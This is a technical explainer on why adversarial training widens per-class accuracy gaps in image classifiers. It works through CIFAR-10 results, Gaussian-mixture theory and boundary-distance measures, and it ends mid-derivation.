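# Why adversarial training widens accuracy gaps between classes: the theoretical explanations and how well they fit

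## What gap between classes does adversarial training open?

Adversarial training makes classifiers, chiefly neural networks that label images, more resistant to small, deliberate changes in their input. This resistance improves on average, but unevenly across classes. Even on image datasets with the same number of training examples in every class, the resulting networks make several times as many mistakes on some classes as on others. Researchers call this problem "robust fairness" and have offered several mathematical explanations for it since about 2020.

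### Training against the worst perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which a classifier now mislabels. Natural training, which uses unperturbed inputs only, leaves image classifiers almost defenceless against such alterations. Adversarial training instead fits the classifier to the worst altered version of each training input. For a classifier f with parameters θ, an input x with label y, a perturbation δ and a loss L that grows as the prediction gets worse, the objective is

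min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ) ].

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging perturbation of each input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, credit this min-max form to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed under a given norm. Most work on class gaps uses the maximum norm, which means each coordinate of the input may change by at most ε. The usual budget for small colour images is 8/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255.

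Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the standard approach is to approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss and then pulls the perturbation back inside the budget.

Two error rates describe the trained classifier, and each can refer to a single class c:

- standard error: the probability that f(x) ≠ c, given that x belongs to class c;
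- robust error: the probability that some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes f(x + δ) ≠ c, given that x belongs to class c.

Robust error is never below standard error, because δ = 0 is within the budget. The difference between them is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Experiments give only a lower bound on robust error, because an attack can miss a successful perturbation that exists. Results from a weaker attack such as PGD are therefore not directly comparable with those from a stronger one such as AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

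### The CIFAR-10 measurements

Most of the theories are meant to explain measurements from *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The team trained two copies of PreAct-ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally large classes. They trained one copy naturally and the other adversarially, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. They then attacked both with 20 steps of PGD at the same budget. The table gives the error rates in per cent, sorted by the standard error after adversarial training. The last column shows differences calculated for this report.

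| Class | Standard error, natural training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Boundary error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 39.5 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 | 38.9 |
| Plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 | 33.2 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 | 37.2 |
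| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 34.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 | 28.2 |

Adversarial training raised the standard error on cats from 11.3% to 34.8%, but on cars only from 1.8% to 6.1%. An attacker could still fool the adversarially trained network on 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars. The paper's running text gives 32.8% and 82.4% for cats, but these discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

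The classes also fall into two clusters by robust accuracy, with cat, dog, bird and deer well apart from the other six. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) found two peaks in the distribution of class-wise robust accuracy for every training method it compared on CIFAR-10. The peaks were furthest apart for ordinary adversarial training and for TRADES, a popular variant that penalises differences between the model's predictions on an input and on its perturbed copy.

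The gap also appears on other data sets, though its size varies. Tian and colleagues measured gaps in robust accuracy between the best and worst classes of up to 40 to 50 points on four data sets, including CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the gap reached about 80 points among the twelve they sampled. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, where overall robust accuracy exceeds 95%, the gap was still 6 points. They also tested four defences against PGD on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy was lowest for cat and highest for car under all four. This agreement between training methods suggests that the cause lies largely in the images.

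### The standard gap, the robust gap and amplification

It is easy to speak of "the gap" as if it were one quantity, when a theory might explain any of three.

The standard gap is the difference in standard error between two classes, and the robust gap is the difference in robust error. After adversarial training, the standard gap between cat and car is 28.7 points and the robust gap is 48.4 points (own calculations, like the other difference below). The robust gap includes the standard gap, and the remaining 19.7 points come from boundary error, so a theory of the standard gap alone would leave about two fifths of the robust gap unexplained. The two error rates also rank the classes differently. Deer have a lower standard error than dogs (20.8% against 26.9%) but a higher robust error (74.7% against 66.4%).

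Amplification, the change in a gap relative to natural training, has a clear meaning for the standard gap but almost none for the robust gap. The standard gap between cat and car was 9.5 points under natural training and grew to 28.7 under adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, the naturally trained network has a robust error of 100% in every class, so its robust gap is zero only because no class has any robustness to lose. At a test budget of zero, the same network's robust gap would equal its standard gap of 9.5 points, and it must fall to zero as the budget grows. Saying that adversarial training "opened" a robust gap of 48.4 points therefore means that it made some classes fairly robust and left others nearly as exposed as before.

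Naturally trained models also have gaps between classes, although Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that the disparity does not exist in such models. In their own table, the natural network errs six times as often on cats as on cars. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a better description in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. They found differences between classes in normally trained networks, and a similar distribution over classes but usually larger differences in adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training triples the gap in standard error between cat and car in percentage points, but the ratio of the two errors falls from 6.3 to 5.7, so the wider gap may merely reflect lower accuracy overall.

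A class's difficulty under natural training does not determine how it fares under adversarial training either. Deer and horse have similar error rates after natural training, at 6.1% and 5.2%, but are 11 points apart after adversarial training. "Hard classes become harder" is a fair summary of the results for cat and dog, but it does not predict the result for deer.

### The gap in later models

Robust networks have improved since these measurements. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 that other researchers had trained in 2022 using a million artificially generated images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 63.34% on average and 35.10% for the worst class. On unperturbed images, its accuracy was 89.01% on average and 75.40% for the worst class. A small network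 that Jin and colleagues trained with ordinary adversarial training reached 47.38% on average and 12.90% for the worst class under the same attack. The larger network and extra data thus raised the worst class's robust accuracy by 22.2 points, but narrowed its gap to the average only from 34.5 points to 28.2 (own calculations).

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*. Their ResNet-18, trained with mildly softened labels, had an average robust accuracy of 52.12% under PGD, but only 24.2% and 30.9% on the two hardest classes. The same classes also tend to be weakest across models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and found that cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four. They used a certified score, which is a guaranteed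 lower bound on the Euclidean size of the perturbation that changes a prediction, so their results support the ranking of the classes but don't give robust accuracies. Most of their models date from 2019 to 2021.

The best average robustness has since risen. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The class-wise evidence above comes from somewhat less robust models. It shows that the gap persisted through a large rise in average robustness, but not how wide the gap is in the most robust models.

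### Why theorists use two Gaussian classes and a linear rule

No formula gives a deep network's error on a single class, such as cats, so theorists study a linear classifier on a Gaussian mixture model, where every quantity has a formula. Each class in this model is a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance. In this setting, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Theorists can vary one property that might make a class difficult, such as its variance, its size or its distance from the other class, while holding the rest fixed. Because they know the distribution, they can also work out the best possible rule for the whole population rather than for a finite sample. The model is simpler than real image classification, since photographs are not normally distributed and CIFAR-10 has ten classes rather than two.

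Xu and colleagues model two equally likely classes in d dimensions, with means at plus and minus (η, ..., η). In every direction, the compact class (label −1) has standard deviation σ and the diffuse class (label +1) has standard deviation Kσ, with K > 1.

A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b from a weight vector w and an offset b, and predicts +1 when the score is positive. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to the score. If the maximum norm of δ is at most ε, coordinate i adds at most ε|wᵢ|, reaching that limit when δᵢ equals ε with the sign of wᵢ. The largest shift is therefore ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In general, the largest shift is ε times the dual norm of w. The dual of the maximum norm is ‖w‖₁, and the Euclidean norm ‖w‖₂ is its own dual. Because the shift does not depend on x, an attacker moves the score of every input in a class by the same amount towards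 the wrong side, and the class's robust error is its standard error after that move.

The problem now collapses to a single dimension (the derivation is the report's own; Xu and colleagues reach the same result by another argument). Rescale w and b so that ‖w‖₂ = 1, which changes no prediction. The scores in each class then follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ or Kσ. After the worst perturbation the mean score of each class lies on its correct side of zero by

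η(w₁ + ... + w_d) − ε‖w‖₁ + b for the diffuse class, and

η(w₁ + ... + w_d) − ε‖w‖₁ − b for the compact class.

The terms in w are the same in both lines, so increasing them lowers both robust errors. When ε is smaller than η, these terms reach their maximum, (η − ε)√d, only if every weight equals 1/√d. Equal weights are therefore best for both classes, whatever the offset b. The same weights are best for natural training, where ε is zero. The only remaining choice is b, which sets the position of the boundary.

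One can therefore replace each input with a single number, t = (x₁ + ... + x_d)/√d. In one class t has mean √d·η and standard deviation Kσ, and in the other it has mean −√d·η and standard deviation σ. An attacker can change t by up to √d·ε. The factor √d explains how invisible changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 0.031 (8/255) can move t by about 1.7 (own calculation).

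Let the boundary lie at t = c. The margin of a class is the Euclidean distance from its mean to the boundary, which is √d·η − c for the diffuse class and √d·η + c for the compact class. Dividing the margin by the class's standard deviation gives the standardised margin. The standard error of the class is Φ(−standardised margin), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. The robust error has the same formula, except that √d·ε is subtracted from the margin before dividing.

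An example constructed for this report uses d = 4, η = 1, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 0.25. The compact class has its mean at −2 and the diffuse class at 2, and an attacker can move a point by 0.5. With the boundary halfway between the means, at c = 0, both margins are 2, but the standardised margins are 2 for the compact class and 1 for the diffuse class. The standard errors are then 2.3% and 15.9%, and the robust errors are 6.7% and 22.7%. Moving only the boundary, to c = −0.5, brings it closer to the compact class and changes the standardised margins to 1.5 and 1.25. The standard errors become 6.7% and 10.6%, so the standard gap falls from 13.6 points to 3.9.

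Much of the theory therefore concerns where a training objective places the boundary between classes, and why. Researchers have proposed four possible causes of the gap. The first is unequal spread. Xu and colleagues prove for the Gaussian model that minimising average robust error moves the boundary towards the class with the wider spread. The second is unequal class size, since a class with R times as many examples carries R times the weight in the average, although this cannot explain a gap on balanced data such as CIFAR-10. The third is closeness to other classes, which Tian and colleagues and Benz and colleagues infer from how often models confuse similar pairs such as cat and dog. The fourth is limited data. Jin and colleagues found that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images need not be the lowest on the test images, so part of the gap may come from the sample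 rather than the objective.

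## Why does the more spread-out class lose when average robust error is minimised?

*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists three earlier theoretical explanations of the class gap that are based on differences in class variance. The earliest is by Xu and colleagues, who proved that, in the balanced two-Gaussian model, the linear rule with the lowest average standard error already makes more mistakes on the diffuse class than on the compact class. They also proved that the linear rule with the lowest average robust error has its boundary even closer to the diffuse class, so it makes even more mistakes there and fewer on the compact class.

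Both results come from the one-dimensional form of the model, with the boundary at t = c. Write h = √d·η for half the distance between the class means. The standardised margins are then

u = (h + c)/σ for the compact class, and

v = (h − c)/(Kσ) for the diffuse class,

and the standard errors are Φ(−u) and Φ(−v). Xu and colleagues describe K in words as a factor between the variances, but their formulas use it as the ratio of the standard deviations, so a variance ratio of 2 means K = √2.

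### Natural training: equal densities at the boundary

Since the classes are equally common, natural training looks for the c that minimises ½Φ(−u) + ½Φ(−v). Suppose the boundary moves a small step towards the diffuse class. The compact inputs in that narrow strip become correct and the diffuse inputs in it become wrong. The average error falls as long as the strip holds more compact inputs than diffuse ones, and it reaches its minimum where the two densities of t are equal:

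φ(u)/σ = φ(v)/(Kσ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal. Cancelling σ and taking logarithms gives

u² − v² = 2 ln K.

The right-hand side is positive because K > 1, so the compact class has the larger standardised margin and the diffuse class has the larger error. The two curves have the same height at the boundary, but beyond it the diffuse curve drops more slowly, which leaves more of the diffuse class on the wrong side. A mistake on either class adds the same amount to the average, so minimising the average does not even out the two error rates.

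To get explicit formulas, combine this relation with u + Kv = 2h/σ, which follows from the definitions of u and v. Substituting one into the other gives a quadratic equation in v. Its smaller root is the minimum. The larger root is a second point of equal density, far out on the other side of the compact class, where the average error has a local maximum. With the abbreviations

A = 2√d·η / ((K² − 1)σ) and q = 2 ln K / (K² − 1),

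the smaller root gives Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues, the standard errors of the optimal natural linear classifier:

compact class: Φ( A − K√(A² + q) )

diffuse class: Φ( −KA + √(A² + q) ).

The boundary itself lies at

c = −h(K² + 1)/(K² − 1) + K√( 4h²/(K² − 1)² + qσ² ).

Xu and colleagues give every coordinate a weight of 1 and write the intercept, b = −√d·c, as a function g(η). A larger intercept puts the boundary closer to the compact class.

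### Robust training: the same problem with closer means

Since an attacker can move every input by √d·ε towards the wrong side, the average robust error is

½Φ( −(h − √d·ε + c)/σ ) + ½Φ( −(h − √d·ε − c)/(Kσ) ).

This is the natural objective with h − √d·ε in place of h, or equivalently η − ε in place of η. So the optimal robust linear classifier is the optimal natural classifier for two hypothetical classes with the same spreads, but with each coordinate of each mean moved towards zero by ε. Its intercept is g(η − ε). Xu and colleagues require 0 < ε < η so that the shifted means do not meet. Lee and colleagues let the distance between the classes vary, and in their version of the model the robust errors again depend on distance and budget only through half the distance per coordinate minus ε.

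The class errors follow from the same substitution. Let B = 2√d(η − ε)/((K² − 1)σ). Putting B in place of A in Theorem 1 gives the robust errors of the new rule. For its standard errors, one has to give each class back the distance that the attacker took away, which is √d·ε before standardising. That yields Theorem 2:

compact class: Φ( B − K√(B² + q) − √d·ε/σ )

diffuse class: Φ( −KB + √(B² + q) − √d·ε/(Kσ) ).

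Corollary 1 compares the two theorems and shows that moving from the natural to the robust optimum lowers the standard error of the compact class and raises that of the diffuse class. The weights are the same in both rules, so the corollary follows if the boundary moves towards the diffuse class as the means come closer together. In the paper's notation, this means the intercept g increases with η.

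If the boundary stays where natural training put it and both means move slightly closer to it, the logarithm of the compact density there rises by u/σ per unit of distance, and that of the diffuse density by v/(Kσ) (own derivation). The compact density rises faster because u is larger than v and σ is smaller than Kσ. Compact inputs then outnumber diffuse ones at the old boundary, so moving it towards the diffuse class reduces the average error. For each unit that the two means move inwards, the boundary moves by (Ku − v)/(Ku + v) units, which is more than (K − 1)/(K + 1) because v is smaller than u.

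Xu and colleagues get the same bound by differentiating g, which rises by more than d(K − 1)/(K + 1) per unit of η. Because g is negative near zero, a budget close to η moves the boundary from the compact side of the midpoint to the other side. This contradicts their statement that the robust intercept stays above zero. Their corollary still holds, because it requires only that the robust intercept be smaller than the natural one.

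Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, separately derived the same thresholds for two Gaussians on a line, with standard deviations 1 and K. They also showed that the robust boundary stays between the shifted means as long as K is at most exp( 2(h − √d·ε)²/σ² ), in the notation used here. If K is larger, the best single boundary lies beyond the shifted mean of the more spread-out class, and the rule misclassifies more than half of that class under attack.

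### The illustrative case in numbers

Xu and colleagues illustrate the theorems with d = 2, η = 2, variances of 1 and 2, and ε = 0.5. They show simulated points and fitted boundaries for this case. The numbers below are this report's own calculations from the formulas.

Here σ = 1, K = √2 = 1.414 and h = 2.828, which gives A = 5.657 and q = 0.693. At the natural optimum, the standardised margins are 2.429 for the compact class and 2.282 for the diffuse class. Their squares differ by 0.693, or 2 ln K, as they should. For the robust optimum, the distance h shrinks by √2 × 0.5 = 0.707 to 2.121, and B is 4.243. The standardised margins under attack are 1.872 for the compact class and 1.676 for the diffuse class. Without the attack, they rise by 0.707 and 0.5 standard deviations respectively, to 2.579 and 2.176.

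The table adds a rule that Tran and colleagues also study, which places the boundary so that the two standard errors are equal.

| Linear rule | Boundary c | Standard error, compact class | Standard error, diffuse class | Average standard error | Standard gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal standard errors | −0.485 | 0.96% | 0.96% | 0.96% | 0 |
| Natural optimum | −0.399 | 0.76% | 1.12% | 0.94% | 0.37 |
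| Robust optimum | −0.250 | 0.50% | 1.48% | 0.99% | 0.98 |

The boundary moves by 0.15 towards the diffuse class, and the gap in standard accuracy grows from about 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. Out of 100,000 inputs from each class, the robust rule makes about 260 fewer mistakes on the compact class and 350 more on the diffuse class.

The CIFAR-10 measurements left open whether the wider gap is just a by-product of lower overall accuracy. In the model it is not, because the average standard error rises by less than 0.05 points while the gap grows by 0.61. Robust training mostly transfers errors from one class to the other. Xu and colleagues chose this model because adversarial training hardly changes its average error.

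The effect is small here only because the classes overlap so little. The four-dimensional example from the previous section (η = 1, σ = 1, K = 2, ε = 0.25) has more overlap and a larger difference in spread. At its natural optimum, c = −0.34, the two classes have standard errors of 4.8% and 12.1%. At its robust optimum, c = −0.08, the standard errors are 2.8% and 14.9%. The gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 12.1 points, while the average standard error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8% (own calculations).

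### How the two classes share the distance between their means

When the classes are far apart relative to their spread, A² is so much larger than q that √(A² + q) is nearly A, and both standardised margins are close to 2h/((K + 1)σ). Because the standardised margins are nearly equal, the boundary divides the distance between the means roughly in proportion to the standard deviations. The compact class gets about 1/(K + 1) of the distance and the diffuse class about K/(K + 1).

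Robust training divides the distance between the shifted means in the same proportion. Measured from the original means, the margins are therefore

√d·ε + 2(h − √d·ε)/(K + 1) for the compact class, and

√d·ε + 2K(h − √d·ε)/(K + 1) for the diffuse class.

Robust training reserves the same distance, √d·ε, in front of each mean and divides only the rest in proportion to spread. Take two means 10 units apart with K = 3. Natural training gives the compact class a margin of 2.5 and the diffuse class 7.5. If an attacker can move each input by 1 unit, robust training reserves 1 unit for each class and divides the remaining 8 into 2 for the compact class and 6 for the diffuse class, so the full margins are 3 and 7. The diffuse class loses because it now gets only half of the 2 reserved units, whereas natural training gave it three quarters of the whole distance. In general, the boundary moves by √d·ε(K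 − 1)/(K + 1), which is the lower bound found above (own derivation).

The approximation is more accurate for the change in the gap between the two classes' standard errors than for the gap under natural training. In the illustrative case, it gives both classes a standard error of 0.96% under natural training, and errors of 0.69% and 1.20% under robust training. The gap therefore grows by 0.51 points, compared with 0.61 from the exact formulas. The approximation misses the 0.37-point gap under natural training because it drops the term 2 ln K.

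The equal-error rule in the table also places the boundary exactly at the proportional division, whatever the distance between the classes. Tran and colleagues prove that, under their conditions on K and ε, the equal-error boundary is always closest to the compact class, the robust optimum is always closest to the diffuse class, and the natural optimum lies between them. They conclude that fairness and robustness require moving the boundary in opposite directions.

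### Which assumptions carry the result

This result requires the classes to have unequal variances. If K = 1, the relation between the margins becomes u² = v², the boundary sits at the midpoint for every budget below η, and both classes have the same error. The optimal robust rule is then the same as the optimal natural rule. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, work out when the two rules coincide for balanced Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix. If the coordinates are independent, the rules coincide exactly when all the nonzero coordinates of the mean have the same size and that size is at least ε. The model of Xu and colleagues meets this condition, though Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice.

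When the condition fails, the robust rule gives less weight to coordinates with small means and none to those whose means are smaller than ε. This lowers accuracy equally for both classes, because the boundary stays halfway between them. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) shows that with equal variances, only a nonzero offset makes the two classes differ in standard or robust error. Unequal class sizes are one source of such an offset.

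Minimising average error contributes to the effect but explains only part of it. Tran and colleagues consider natural training that minimises the sum of the two class errors plus a penalty of λ times the gap between them. This gives the worse class a weight of 1 + λ and the better class a weight of 1 − λ. Once λ reaches (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is 0.17 in the illustrative case, the optimum is the equal-error rule and the standard gap disappears.

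Replacing the average in robust training is less effective. If training minimised the larger of the two robust errors, the optimum would make them equal, placing the boundary exactly at the proportional division between the shifted means. The standard error rates would then be 0.69% and 1.20%, so about half of the 0.98-point standard gap would remain (own calculation). The remaining gap comes from giving both classes the same perturbation budget, regardless of how the objective combines their errors.

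The trade-off at the boundary depends on the classes being equal in size. If the diffuse class were K times as common as the compact class, its greater numbers would exactly offset its lower density, and the natural optimum would have no gap. Robust training would still move the boundary towards the diffuse class (own calculation). *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) calls the case of Xu and colleagues a toy example because of its specific means, variances and norm. It instead studies unequal class sizes with a shared covariance matrix. The choice of norm makes little difference here, because with a Euclidean budget the attacker moves t by ε rather than √d·ε, but the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

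The restriction to linear rules is harder to justify. It is harmless for equally common Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix, since *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that a linear rule is the best defence among all classifiers in that case. The proof does not cover classes with different variances. For those, the best natural rule is a sphere around the compact class, and in many dimensions it can be far better than any linear rule. A typical compact input lies about √d·σ from its class mean, while a typical diffuse input lies at least about √d·Kσ from the same point. For large d, a sphere between these distances separates the classes almost perfectly, even if their means coincide (own calculation). A linear rule can't use this difference in distance. A deep network may be able to, so the theorems do not automatically apply to networks.

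Even among linear rules, the simple formulas depend on the model's symmetry. When two classes have different covariance matrices, the best weight direction generally has no closed form, and *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2017) describes an iterative search for it. Xu and colleagues don't need a search because symmetry makes equal weights optimal in their model.

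### Adding features too weak to survive an attack

Corollary 1 implies that adversarial training should make the compact class more accurate, but on CIFAR-10 the standard error rose in every class. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks behave this way and extend the model in their appendix. They add many more coordinates, whose class means are ±γ, with γ smaller than ε. Each of these coordinates carries a little information, but an attacker can reverse it. The natural rule uses them, and the robust rule gives them no weight. In this extended model, the standard error of the diffuse class rises by more than that of the compact class (Theorem 3).

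In a numerical example (own calculation), adding 32 coordinates with γ = 0.25 to the illustrative case, with the same variances as before, increases half the distance between the means from 2.83 to √10 ≈ 3.16. The natural optimum's standard error falls to 0.35% for the compact class and 0.52% for the diffuse class. The robust optimum does not use the new coordinates, so its standard errors stay at 0.50% and 1.48%. Robust training now makes both classes worse off, the compact class by 0.15 percentage points and the diffuse class by 0.96. Here, it discards weak features, which hurts both classes, and moves the boundary, which helps the compact class and hurts the diffuse class.

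The proof of Theorem 3 is looser than those of the first two theorems. It compares how much standardised margin each class loses and treats this as a comparison of error rates. The step is valid as long as the mean of the diffuse class stays on the correct side of the boundary, because the same loss of margin then adds more errors in the class that started with the smaller margin (own check). The compact class gets worse only if the weak features contributed enough to outweigh what it gains from the boundary shift.

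### Why the theorems concern the objective

Xu and colleagues state Corollary 1 for "adversarially trained models", but their proofs define the robust classifier as the linear rule with the lowest average robust error on the whole population. They use no training procedure, finite sample or approximate attack such as PGD. In their work on average accuracy, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues distinguish between accuracy that adversarial training loses through a shortcoming of the algorithm and accuracy it loses because the data distribution gives the natural and robust objectives different optima. The boundary shift comes from the second cause. A better optimiser, a stronger attack during training or unlimited data would therefore bring a linear classifier closer to the robust optimum, and so closer to the accuracy gap between classes at that optimum.

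Robust error has a limit of this kind even when the rules need not be linear. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that, for two equally common classes, the lowest achievable robust error is ½(1 − D). Here D is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when the inputs of one class are paired with those of the other. D depends only on the two distributions and the budget. The result limits the average error but does not determine how the errors divide between the classes.

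In practice, adversarial training minimises a smooth loss rather than the error rate. A smooth loss such as the logistic loss penalises a mistake more heavily the further the input lies beyond the boundary, which changes where the optimal boundary falls. Xu and colleagues simulated the illustrative case by fitting a logistic regression both naturally and adversarially, and found that the adversarial boundary lay closer to the diffuse class than the natural one did. They report similar observations for a small nonlinear network.

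The exponential loss, which penalises distant mistakes still more heavily, allows an exact check (own derivation). Minimising its average over both classes puts the boundary at −h(K² − 1)/(2(K² + 1)), and training against the attacker again replaces h by h − √d·ε. In the illustrative case, this moves the boundary from −0.471 to −0.354. The diffuse class's standard error rises from 0.98% to 1.22% while the other class's falls from 0.92% to 0.67%, so the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.56 points. The diffuse class has more distant mistakes, so the heavier penalty on them reduces its error and nearly closes the gap under natural training. The boundary still moves towards the diffuse class once the attacker brings the means closer together.

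## Whose margin does a uniform perturbation budget use up?

Corollary 1 of Xu and colleagues compares the standard errors of the natural optimum and the robust optimum. The robust errors of these two classifiers show that attacking the natural optimum hurts the compact class more, and that only retraining against the attack shifts the disadvantage to the diffuse class.

### Attacking a boundary that stays where it is

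Suppose the boundary stays where natural training put it. The attacker shifts both classes by the same distance, √d·ε. Measured in each class's standard deviations, that shift is √d·ε/σ for the compact class and √d·ε/(Kσ) for the diffuse class, so the compact class loses K times as much standardised margin.

In the illustrative case (d = 2, η = 2, variances of 1 and 2, ε = 0.5), the attack reduces the compact class's standardised margin by 0.71, from 2.43 to 1.72, and the diffuse class's by 0.50, from 2.28 to 1.78. The compact class therefore goes from having the larger margin to having the smaller one. The table compares the errors before and under attack with those of the robust optimum (own calculations).

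| Linear rule | Compact class, standard error | Compact class, robust error | Diffuse class, standard error | Diffuse class, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural optimum | 0.76% | 4.3% | 1.12% | 3.7% |
| Robust optimum | 0.50% | 3.1% | 1.48% | 4.7% |

With the natural boundary, the compact class's robust error is 0.5 points higher than the diffuse class's, but after retraining it is 1.6 points lower.

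The density of each class near the boundary explains the first row. At the natural optimum, the two densities are equal at the boundary, so a tiny budget pushes nearly the same share of each class across. Further in, the compact class's density climbs more steeply, so a larger budget reaches more compact inputs than diffuse ones. The compact class loses more inputs to the attack at every budget (own derivation). Its density is higher than the diffuse class's up to a certain distance inside the boundary and lower beyond it, so its excess loss grows and then shrinks. The excess never reaches zero, because once the attack succeeds on every input, it equals the standard gap, which is positive.

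The compact class also starts with fewer errors, so losing more inputs to the attack does not always leave it with the higher error rate. In the illustrative case, its error rate becomes the higher one only when ε exceeds about 0.36. In the four-dimensional example used earlier (η = 1, σ = 1, K = 2, ε = 0.25), the attack raises the natural rule's error from 4.8% to 12.3% on the compact class and from 12.1% to 17.9% on the diffuse class. The increase is larger for the compact class, but the diffuse class has the higher error rate until ε reaches about 0.49 (own calculations).

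Retraining moves the boundary towards the diffuse class because the attack crowds more compact inputs than diffuse ones near it. In the illustrative case, a narrow strip at the natural boundary holds about 16 compact inputs for every 10 diffuse ones under attack, so the move lowers the average robust error, as the previous section derived. Out of 100,000 inputs from each class, the move prevents about 1,190 errors under attack in the compact class and adds about 950 in the diffuse class. The average robust error falls only from 3.99% to 3.87% (own calculations). The diffuse class ends up worse because retraining gives some of its margin to the compact class, although the attack itself had added fewer errors in the diffuse class.

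The CIFAR-10 measurements cannot confirm the part of this account that concerns a fixed boundary, because at 8/255 the naturally trained network fails completely in every class. Seeing which class loses accuracy first under attack would require a much smaller test budget.

### Measuring how close a class lies to the boundary

On a simpler reading, a budget uses up a class's margin when perturbations of that size can push the class's inputs across the decision boundary. The class whose inputs lie closest to the boundary therefore fails first as the budget grows. This reading only compares distances within one trained classifier, so it needs no assumption about spread or retraining.

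Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measure how groups differ in their distance from the decision boundary. For a group of inputs and a distance τ, they compute the share of the group that the classifier labels correctly and that lies more than τ from the boundary. At τ = 0 this share is the group's standard accuracy, and at τ equal to the perturbation budget it is the group's robust accuracy in the same norm. They plot the share against τ and compare the area under the curve with the area for the rest of the data. They call a clear difference between the two robustness bias.

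In one illustration, two classifiers both label the same points without error. Under the first, 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other lie within a given perturbation budget of the decision boundary, while under the second, 30% of each do. Standard accuracy therefore doesn't indicate which group is closer to the boundary.

Exact distances to the decision boundary can be computed for simple models such as multinomial logistic regression, but not for deep networks, so Nanda and colleagues use bounds. Two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, search for a small change to the input that flips the label, and the size of that change is an upper bound on the distance. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. It replaces the network's output with an average over noisy copies of the input, then computes a radius within which, with high probability, the averaged prediction cannot change.

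They checked the bounds against exact distances for 151 groups, defined by class, gender or race, in five image data sets. Each attack matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 groups (83%), and randomised smoothing matched it for 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time, so smoothing is a fairly weak guide to class differences here, perhaps because it measures the averaged classifier instead of the original one.

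Nanda and colleagues found that every network they tested on photographs of faces was less robust for people aged 40 to 60 than for other groups. The results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 depended on the network. They conclude that both the data and the learned boundary affect these differences. They used only natural training, so their evidence concerns fixed natural boundaries, not the gap that adversarial training opens.

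The area under the curve can also rank two classes differently from their robust errors. At the robust optimum of the illustrative case, the diffuse class is about 20% more robust than the compact class by area (3.09 against 2.58), but its robust error is higher, at 4.7% against 3.1% (own calculation). The mean of the diffuse class is far from the boundary, but its wide spread leaves more inputs within the attacker's reach. The area also counts how far the safest inputs lie from the boundary, which doesn't affect robust error at a budget of 0.5.

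A similar problem affects the average distance over all inputs. Tran and colleagues prove that, among the natural, robust and equal-error optima, the equal-error rule has the smallest average distance to its boundary, and they use this to explain why fairness makes a model more vulnerable. The proof is short for two equally common classes (own derivation). The average distance is smallest when the boundary lies at the median of the pooled inputs, and it lies there exactly when the two classes have equal standard error rates.

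In the illustrative case, however, the average distances for the equal-error, natural and robust rules are 2.8362, 2.8364 and 2.8374. They differ by about 0.04%, while the average robust error falls from 4.18% to 3.99% and then to 3.87% (own calculations). The average distance ranks the rules correctly but varies too little to explain how much robustness changes. The share of each class within the budget is a better measure, because adding the inputs that are already misclassified gives the class's robust error.

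### Estimating the distance in a deep network

A rough estimate of an input's distance to the boundary requires only one gradient. Let g(x) be the lead of the correct class's score over a rival's. Close to x, the lead after a perturbation δ is approximately

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

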